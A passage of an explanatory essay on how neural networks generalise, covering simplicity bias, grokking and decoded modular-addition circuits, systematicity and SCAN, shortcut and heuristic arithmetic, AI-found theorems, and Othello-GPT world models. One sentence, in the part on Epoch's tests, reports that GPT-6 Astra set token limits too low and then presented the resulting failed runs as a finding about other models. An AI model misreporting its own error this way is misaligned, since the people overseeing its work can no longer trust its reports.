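where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. One of their illustrations is telling water birds from land birds in photographs, where water birds usually appear in front of water. The costs in this table are invented to show how the choice changes:

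| Rule | L | D | Total, 1,000 photos | Total, 10,000 photos | Total, 1,000,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for water in the background | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Look at the bird | 1,100 | 0.1 | 1,200 | **2,100** | 101,100 |
| Look at the bird and at clues to where the photo was taken | 11,100 | 0 | 11,100 | 11,100 | **11,100** |

With little data, the learner relies on the background and fails when a water bird stands on land. With more data, it relies on the bird itself, which works anywhere. With still more, it also learns which birds are common at particular sites, and may do worse at a new site. Simplicity bias is harmful in the first case, but later helps by delaying the switch to the site-specific rule. Marty and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits with added misleading colours and watermarks, and report that trained networks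 moved between features in the predicted order.

On this account, researchers can use a network's preference for simple functions to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs only if they also know which rules are simple for that network, how well each fits the training data, and how many training examples there were. Marty and colleagues could estimate how simple each rule was because they had put the competing features into the images themselves. With the training text of a large language model, researchers usually don't know which rules to compare.

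## The view that networks generalise by learning the underlying rule

A network might succeed on new inputs because it computes the rule that produced the training data. The best evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, where the rule is known exactly and researchers could work out the network's calculation from its weights.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of mathematical operations. Many of these used modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could learn about it only from the equations in which it appeared.

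In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps, but showed almost no sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and approached perfect accuracy there only near a million. They called this late rise in accuracy "grokking".

When a network was trained on 25–30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network had only memorised its examples by the end of training, even with 95% of the table. That formula is short, so a network can fail to learn a rule that a person would call simple.

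### The algorithm for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data. From its weights and activations, they worked out the following algorithm:

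1. The embedding places each number a on a circle, as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
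4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is 360/7, or about 51.4°, further round the circle. The cosine and sine are about −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 ≈ 0.97 for the sum. These are the coordinates of 2, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. The score cos(2π(5 + 4 − c)/7) is 1 at c = 2 and about 0.62 at c = 3. The table shows the scores as more frequencies are added:

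| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

As waves are added, the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one grows from 0.38 to 1.60 and then 3.50, because all the waves peak together only at the correct answer. This matters more with 113 possible answers, since with k = 1 alone the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

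Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Ten directions in the MLP layer represent the sum, with a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. The account therefore passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency and covers nearly everything this network does.

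Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers see what happened before test accuracy jumped. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training examples. For the first 1,400 passes this made little difference, because the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies raised the loss more and more, so the network was gradually coming to rely on the rule, although its test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the rule.

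### Why the rule replaces memorisation

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest why training abandons a memorised solution that already fits the data. Even after the network gets every training answer right, the loss keeps falling as it gives those answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training gradually favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the same scores with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added, while a circuit that computes the rule does not, so the rule is more efficient above some critical number of examples. Grokking occurs if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, though Varma and colleagues don't know why it is slower.

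This resembles the trade-off between short and accurate descriptions in Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity bias, but here researchers can directly measure how large the weights need to be. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which networks can only memorise, and found that larger datasets required larger weights to produce the same scores. Networks that computed the trigonometric rule did not need larger weights as the dataset grew.

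The theory also predicted behaviour that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on a small enough part of its data, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should lose the rule. In the experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the remaining dataset was below a critical size, which was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Networks often forget when they train on new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six finished with a mixture of the two solutions and middling test accuracy.

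These predictions are strong evidence for the theory when networks are trained with weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known run used none. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect.

Grokking alone is also weak evidence that a network has found a rule. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The case for a learned rule in modular addition therefore rests on the algorithm decoded from the network, and the delay in generalisation adds little.

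### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. In their experiments with addition modulo 59, some networks used another algorithm, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line through the centre that joins 2 and 8. So do the midpoints of 12 and 4 and of 6 and 10, and all three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. The network can therefore read the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. Its score for an answer c is

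|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, for instance, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

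The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. As the researchers reduced the influence of attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza. Both kinds of network were perfectly accurate on new pairs, so accuracy can show that a network computes the right function, but not how.

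Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had embeddings that formed circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the others add. Those networks may also compute the rule, but the only evidence is that they give the right answers.

An algorithm can look disorderly only because researchers analyse it the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) revisits multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier work had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. The pattern becomes simple when the numbers are written as powers of the same base and compared by their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. The network adds the exponents, which turns multiplication into the addition that researchers had already decoded.

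### Circuits traced in a language model

Nobody can read a whole language model in this way, but researchers can trace parts of its calculation for a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which they and others at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained 30 million substitute units to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Only about 235 were active per token on average, and most were easier to interpret than neurons. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations at one point in a model, whereas these units stand in for the calculation itself.
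2. For a given prompt, they added corrections for whatever the units failed to reproduce and kept the model's attention patterns fixed. Each unit's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a fixed number.
3. They removed the units and connections that had little influence on the answer, and grouped the remaining units by hand.
4. They suppressed or strengthened groups of units in the original model to check whether the effects matched the resulting diagram.

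For "36 + 59", the diagram has three main paths. Two estimate the sum at somewhere near 92, one more precisely than the other. The third determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together the three paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the units for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right size but the wrong last digit. They warn against reading too much into the exact number, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91.

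Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the "6 + 9" unit was also active in tables of costs, astronomical timings and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" unit with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model learned a piece of arithmetic that it can use far beyond written sums. However, that piece is a memorised one-digit addition, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the whole process as several heuristics working together, so the result also fits the view that networks recombine shortcuts.

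Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated California units taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this result, so the model must be able to look up the capital of whatever state the intermediate units represent. But the diagram also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

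Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Because the method keeps attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why the model moves information from one word to another. The substitute units may also work differently from the neurons they replace, so the experiments on the original model are better evidence than the diagrams.

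### Toy tasks and chosen examples

These results may be weak evidence about how large models generalise. Modular addition has one exact rule and a small, complete table of inputs, and the networks are trained on the same examples thousands of times. A language model is trained on much of its text only a few times and has to learn many regularities, most of them with exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to large-scale training on text. Varma and colleagues' explanation of a sharp jump requires that there be no circuits intermediate between memorising and the rule, but they expect circuits in realistic models to differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

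Researchers have recently looked for similar processes in language models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated pairs whose crucial phrase had appeared in the training text from pairs whose phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the models succeeded on the unseen phrases only after a delay. We would expect this delay if the models learned particular phrases first and something more general later, but it doesn't show what they learned. In a study by Chen and colleagues, cited in the survey, attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before a model's grammar scores improved, much as the addition circuit formed before the jump in test accuracy.

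There is also evidence that pretrained language models use parts of the Clock algorithm. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work that found that a model arranges numbers along a helix and builds the position of a sum from the positions of the two inputs. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months and plain numbers with the same neurons, which also supports a shared mechanism. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in models trained only on addition, whether such periodic patterns emerge depends on how the text is split into tokens. A periodic arrangement of numbers is therefore weaker evidence for the algorithm than an intervention that changes the model's sum.

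Researchers may also have chosen the language-model examples because tracing worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues say their cases are a biased sample and describe them as existence proofs. One good example is enough to refute the claim that language models can only repeat memorised answers, but it doesn't show how often they do anything else.

Automation lets researchers examine more than a few chosen prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the units or neurons in each diagram, which people used to do by hand. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both the grouping and the descriptions, and recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. The 97 prompts are good evidence that the Dallas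 example wasn't a lucky find. However, they all have the same two-step structure, so they don't show how common such steps are in ordinary text.

Even in modular addition, the evidence is limited to in-distribution generalisation. The test pairs are new, but the numbers in them all occur in training. If a number never appeared as an input, the network would have no examples from which to learn its place on the circle, and could not add it to anything. A person who knows how to add modulo 113 could add that number without having seen examples of it.

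## The view that networks recombine patterns and shortcuts

Some researchers expect gaps like the missing number in modular addition wherever networks are used. They think a network learns many patterns and combines whichever ones fit the input, so it fails when none fit, even if the underlying rule is simple.

### The argument from systematic thought

An early version of this argument concerned the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks were the wrong model of how people think. They pointed out that nobody who speaks English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. If people learned English from an enormous phrase book, such gaps would be common, because one can memorise any page without the others. A capacity is "systematic" if having one ability brings closely related ones with it. Their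 argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
3. A network's node for "John loves the girl" has no parts, so its presence implies nothing about a node for "the girl loves John".
4. The mind is therefore not a network of this kind, except perhaps at a lower level, where a network might implement a system of symbols.

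Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a systematic network by adding the matching node every time. They objected that the theory of networks allows unsystematic ones just as easily, so it needs a mechanism that produces only systematic networks.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that the parts of a thought can vary with context. For example, the representation of coffee we get by comparing "can with coffee" to "can without coffee" differs from the one we get by comparing "tree with coffee" to "tree without coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that inference needs more than a resemblance between contexts. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

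Smolensky's better reply came in 1990, with a way to build structure out of vectors. Each word gets a vector, as does each grammatical role. To put a word in a role, one multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector. Let John be (1, 0), the girl (0, 1), the role of lover (1, 0) and the role of loved one (0, 1). Leaving out the verb,

John loves the girl = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

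the girl loves John = (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

The first and third entries give the lover's vector, which is (1, 0) for John in the first sentence and (0, 1) for the girl in the second. A network that can build one of these vectors has everything it needs to build the other.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, cited such work as evidence that structured representation could not be what divided the two camps. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge also contains a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* spells out. A network that doesn't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it unclear whether any of the proposed networks had met the challenge. Smolensky's construction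 proves that a network can represent structure, but only experiments can show whether training would produce such a network.

### SCAN and its successor

In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on SCAN. SCAN is a set of about 21,000 commands, such as "jump twice", that the network has to translate into actions (JUMP JUMP). Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

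| Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training included only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks had seen "walk twice" and "look twice", and had learned that "jump" means JUMP, but they almost never interpreted "jump twice" correctly. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that they had learned a real regularity in the training set, where "jump" never appears with other words.

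A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), removed this obstacle by testing new arrangements of words that the networks had already seen in combination, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably, but still not systematically. Convolutional networks, a design best known for image recognition, did better than recurrent ones. However, *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so a high score would not have been conclusive either.

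Later language models scored much higher on SCAN. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into simpler ones and solve those in order. The model got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the long commands, compared with only 16% when it was given ordinary step-by-step examples. Although SCAN had been public for years, memorised answers can't explain the difference, because they would have helped with both kinds of example. However, people had supplied the method for splitting the commands.

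In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a result in *Nature* that comes closer to answering Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own made-up words and rules, so "dax" might mean a red circle in one task and something else in the next. In each task the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations, so memorising word meanings from earlier tasks did not help. On a test of this kind people gave the right answer 81% of the time and the network 82%, and the network made some of the same mistakes. When trained the same way on SCAN, it had an error rate under 1% on the "jump" test but failed every one of the long commands.

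This training is a mechanism of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because it penalises any network that treats related combinations differently. Lake and Baroni didn't build symbols into the network, but a defender of the 1988 argument can still say that it learned to implement them. Confirming that would require examining its activations. The network's failure on long commands suggests that it became systematic only in the respects that its training rewarded.

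### Shortcuts in images

Geirhos and colleagues, in a 2020 review, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as looking for water behind a bird. The best-known example comes from their earlier experiment, in which they altered photographs so that shape and texture disagreed, for instance by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a common image classifier, chose it 22% of the time. Ordinary photographs would not reveal the classifier's reliance on texture, because shape and texture agree in them.

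The preference depends on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on images whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. In 2023 a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters reached 87%. These networks may rely on other shortcuts that nobody has tested for, but the texture result no longer supports the general claim that networks can't learn shape.

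### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Failures on unusual inputs are only indirect evidence about how a network works. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, and used activation patching to find which parts matter for completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the second half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough to get the answers right.

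Each of these neurons responded to a narrow pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or within a certain range. No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets a higher score from all three.

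Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into these types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several of the types that applied to a given sum. They also followed another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, through training and found that the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

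Sums that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. However, the neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the sums it got wrong.

This is strong evidence that the individual neurons have narrow functions. It is weaker evidence against a common rule, because the researchers chose the types and counted a neuron as a match if 60% of the prompts overlapped. Feucht and colleagues found circles of period 2 and 10 in a closely related Llama model, and a neuron that reads one of these could easily be mistaken for a heuristic about even numbers or last digits. The Clock algorithm for modular addition also sums many partial scores, each of which is high for several wrong answers, but it is considered an algorithm because the same formula covers every input. The useful question about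 Llama is therefore how completely its rules cover the possible sums. They leave gaps, since the model gets some sums wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving models' mathematical ability might require fundamental changes to their training and design. Since then, companies have changed training substantially, teaching models to write out long chains of reasoning and rewarding correct results. A model that writes out its steps can also do column addition one digit at a time, whatever method it uses to add single digits.

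### Reasoning steps outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, extends beyond the patterns in the training data. They trained small language models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The tasks combined two operations on short strings. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning ABCD into NOPQ, and the other rotates the order of the letters, turning ABCD into BCDA.

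The models were always right on combinations they had practised. When they had practised both operations but not the required combination, they got 0.01% exactly right. They also failed on strings of new lengths. Some answers had sensible-looking steps but a wrong result. A little more training on the new combination quickly fixed the failure. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a wider training distribution, not as true generalisation.

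The experiment shows that a network can produce fluent steps without having learned a general method. It is weaker evidence about large models, for the same reason that grokking is. A small network trained on only two operations has never been rewarded for combining operations in general. Lake and Baroni's network had been, because it was trained on a great many small tasks.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

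People often express this view by saying that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between their training examples. In 2021 Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun took this claim literally in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They used a standard definition, in which a new input is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the training points. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

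New inputs with many dimensions rarely fall inside the convex hull of the training data. To be in the hull, a point must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values in every dimension. With N training points and independent values, the chance of this in one dimension is (N − 1)/(N + 1). A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with 1,000 training images the chance for all of them is (999/1,001)³⁰⁷², or about 0.2%. The chance of being in the hull is lower still, because the hull is far smaller than the box defined by these ranges. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs aren't independent, so the calculation isn't exact for them, but the general result is similar. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of training points needed before new points usually fall inside the hull grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for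 100 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that even though photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, new ones can still fall outside the hull of the training data if that variation follows a curved surface. The simplest case is a circle, where one number, the angle, specifies a point's position. A new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of the training points, however many there are, because the hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle.

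The slogan is therefore false if "interpolate" has this meaning. But most people would call a point between two neighbouring training angles on the circle an interpolation, so the definition misses what they mean. A program that stores every training image and gives a new one the label of its nearest neighbour also works outside the hull nearly all the time. That program has learned no rule, so the argument refutes only a bad formulation of the view.

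### New theorems and old ideas

Unsolved mathematical problems are a harder test, because there is no known answer to retrieve. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that maps vectors to vectors and respects addition and scaling, as a matrix does. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant line. The problem asks whether every bounded operator (one that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor) on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

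An internal Claude model found an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that the paper is only five pages long. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal proof, ran it through three independent checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

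Retrieval may explain some other AI results. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. Retrieval doesn't explain the invariant subspace result. Mathematicians had known counterexamples for decades in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces in which angles need not be defined, but they knew of none in Hilbert spaces, and a 2023 preprint by Per Enflo had argued for the opposite answer. The model may well have adapted ideas from the older constructions. Experts can check this by comparing the proof with those constructions, because it is short enough to read. This makes it better evidence about how a model generalises than the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17.4 million lines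 of computer-checked code and which, according to Novaknown, nobody can explain.

Models look much less inventive in tests by the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Only GPT-5.6 Sol made any progress, achieving about 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying older techniques.

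The second test doesn't isolate a lack of ideas, though. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper still didn't match its result, so carrying out an idea was also an obstacle. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models in an experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as a finding about those models.

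Feedback probably explains part of the contrast between the theorem and the office work. A proof checker rejects a false step at once, so a model can try many combinations of known techniques and keep those that pass. There is no comparable check for a dull research question or a badly designed experiment. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Anthropic's unreleased model may also be stronger than the models Epoch tested.

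### What "recombination" can still mean

Recombination fits both facts only if it includes choosing known techniques, adapting them and fitting them into a long argument in which every step depends on the others, not just matching an input to stored patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have considered this a lesser substitute for systematic thought. They note that David Hume explained the idea of a unicorn by a faculty of imagination that takes ideas apart and recombines the pieces, and that this faculty gave him what the networks of their day lacked.

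The broader the meaning of "recombine", however, the less the view rules out. Every formal proof combines fixed axioms by fixed rules. Go Check Yourself found that the invariant subspace proof uses only three of Lean's standard axioms, so in the broadest sense it "only recombines", as does everything a human mathematician has proved in the same system. Zhao and colleagues' interpretation of their repair experiment carries a similar risk, because no success can count against the view if every success is taken to show that the case was within the training distribution.

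The recombination view can still be refuted if its holders say in advance which pieces a network has and which combinations it can't make. Some versions have already been refuted. Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment refuted, at least for commands of familiar length, the claim that a network without built-in symbols will not learn to combine words systematically. The claim that language models can only repeat results from their training text was refuted in 2026. A narrower claim, that models don't invent *methods* absent from that text, has not been refuted. Owen and Bye's test is a good way to check it, because they know which method the model has never seen. If a model found an equally good method without copying, that would refute the claim for that case. To test Zhao and colleagues' result, researchers could teach a large model several invented operations separately, then test it on long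 combinations it has never practised. If its accuracy fell no faster than its errors on single steps would predict, the lack of practice on those combinations would not be what limits it.

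## Whether networks build a model of the world behind their data

A network that has learned the rule behind its data should handle any sequence of events the rule allows. If it instead recombines stored patterns, it should fail on sequences that none of those patterns fit, even when they lead to a familiar situation. Researchers can test which prediction holds when they know the exact situation behind the data, such as the position on a game board or a taxi's location in a city.

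### What would count as a world model

According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, also require that the network's computation pass through this representation. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns a camera image into a position on a floor plan, and that position into motor commands. They also require checks that the world model isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. For example, if the camera printed the robot's coordinates on every image, finding them inside the network would be very weak evidence of a world model.

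A testable claim that a network has a world model therefore has three parts:

- Some internal state tracks the situation.
- That state updates correctly after each event, whatever sequence of events came before.
- The network uses it, so editing the state changes the output in the way the new situation would require.

As with Harding's test of use, the third part requires an intervention.

### Othello-GPT

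In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no rules, picture of the board or information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate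 was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then ran the later layers as usual. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Stored patterns can't easily explain this second result, because no training game could have contained those positions.

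*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, though, that a probe with a hidden layer might itself have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found, as mentioned earlier, that linear probes are almost perfectly accurate for "mine" (the disc belongs to the player about to move) and "yours", but not for black and white. This difference makes sense if the network stores "mine". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and a linear probe can't work that out from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

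The simpler code also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to change a disc's owner, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Many discs never change colour, so a probe could still score well even if the network had not worked out which ones do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline that showed the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The probe recovered 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. If ignoring flips gave a score of 0.87, for instance, a probe that reached 0.99 would have recovered 0.12 of the missing 0.13. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello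 and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

However, Othello-GPT doesn't rely on its internal board alone. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these endgames, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

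### Maps of places and dates

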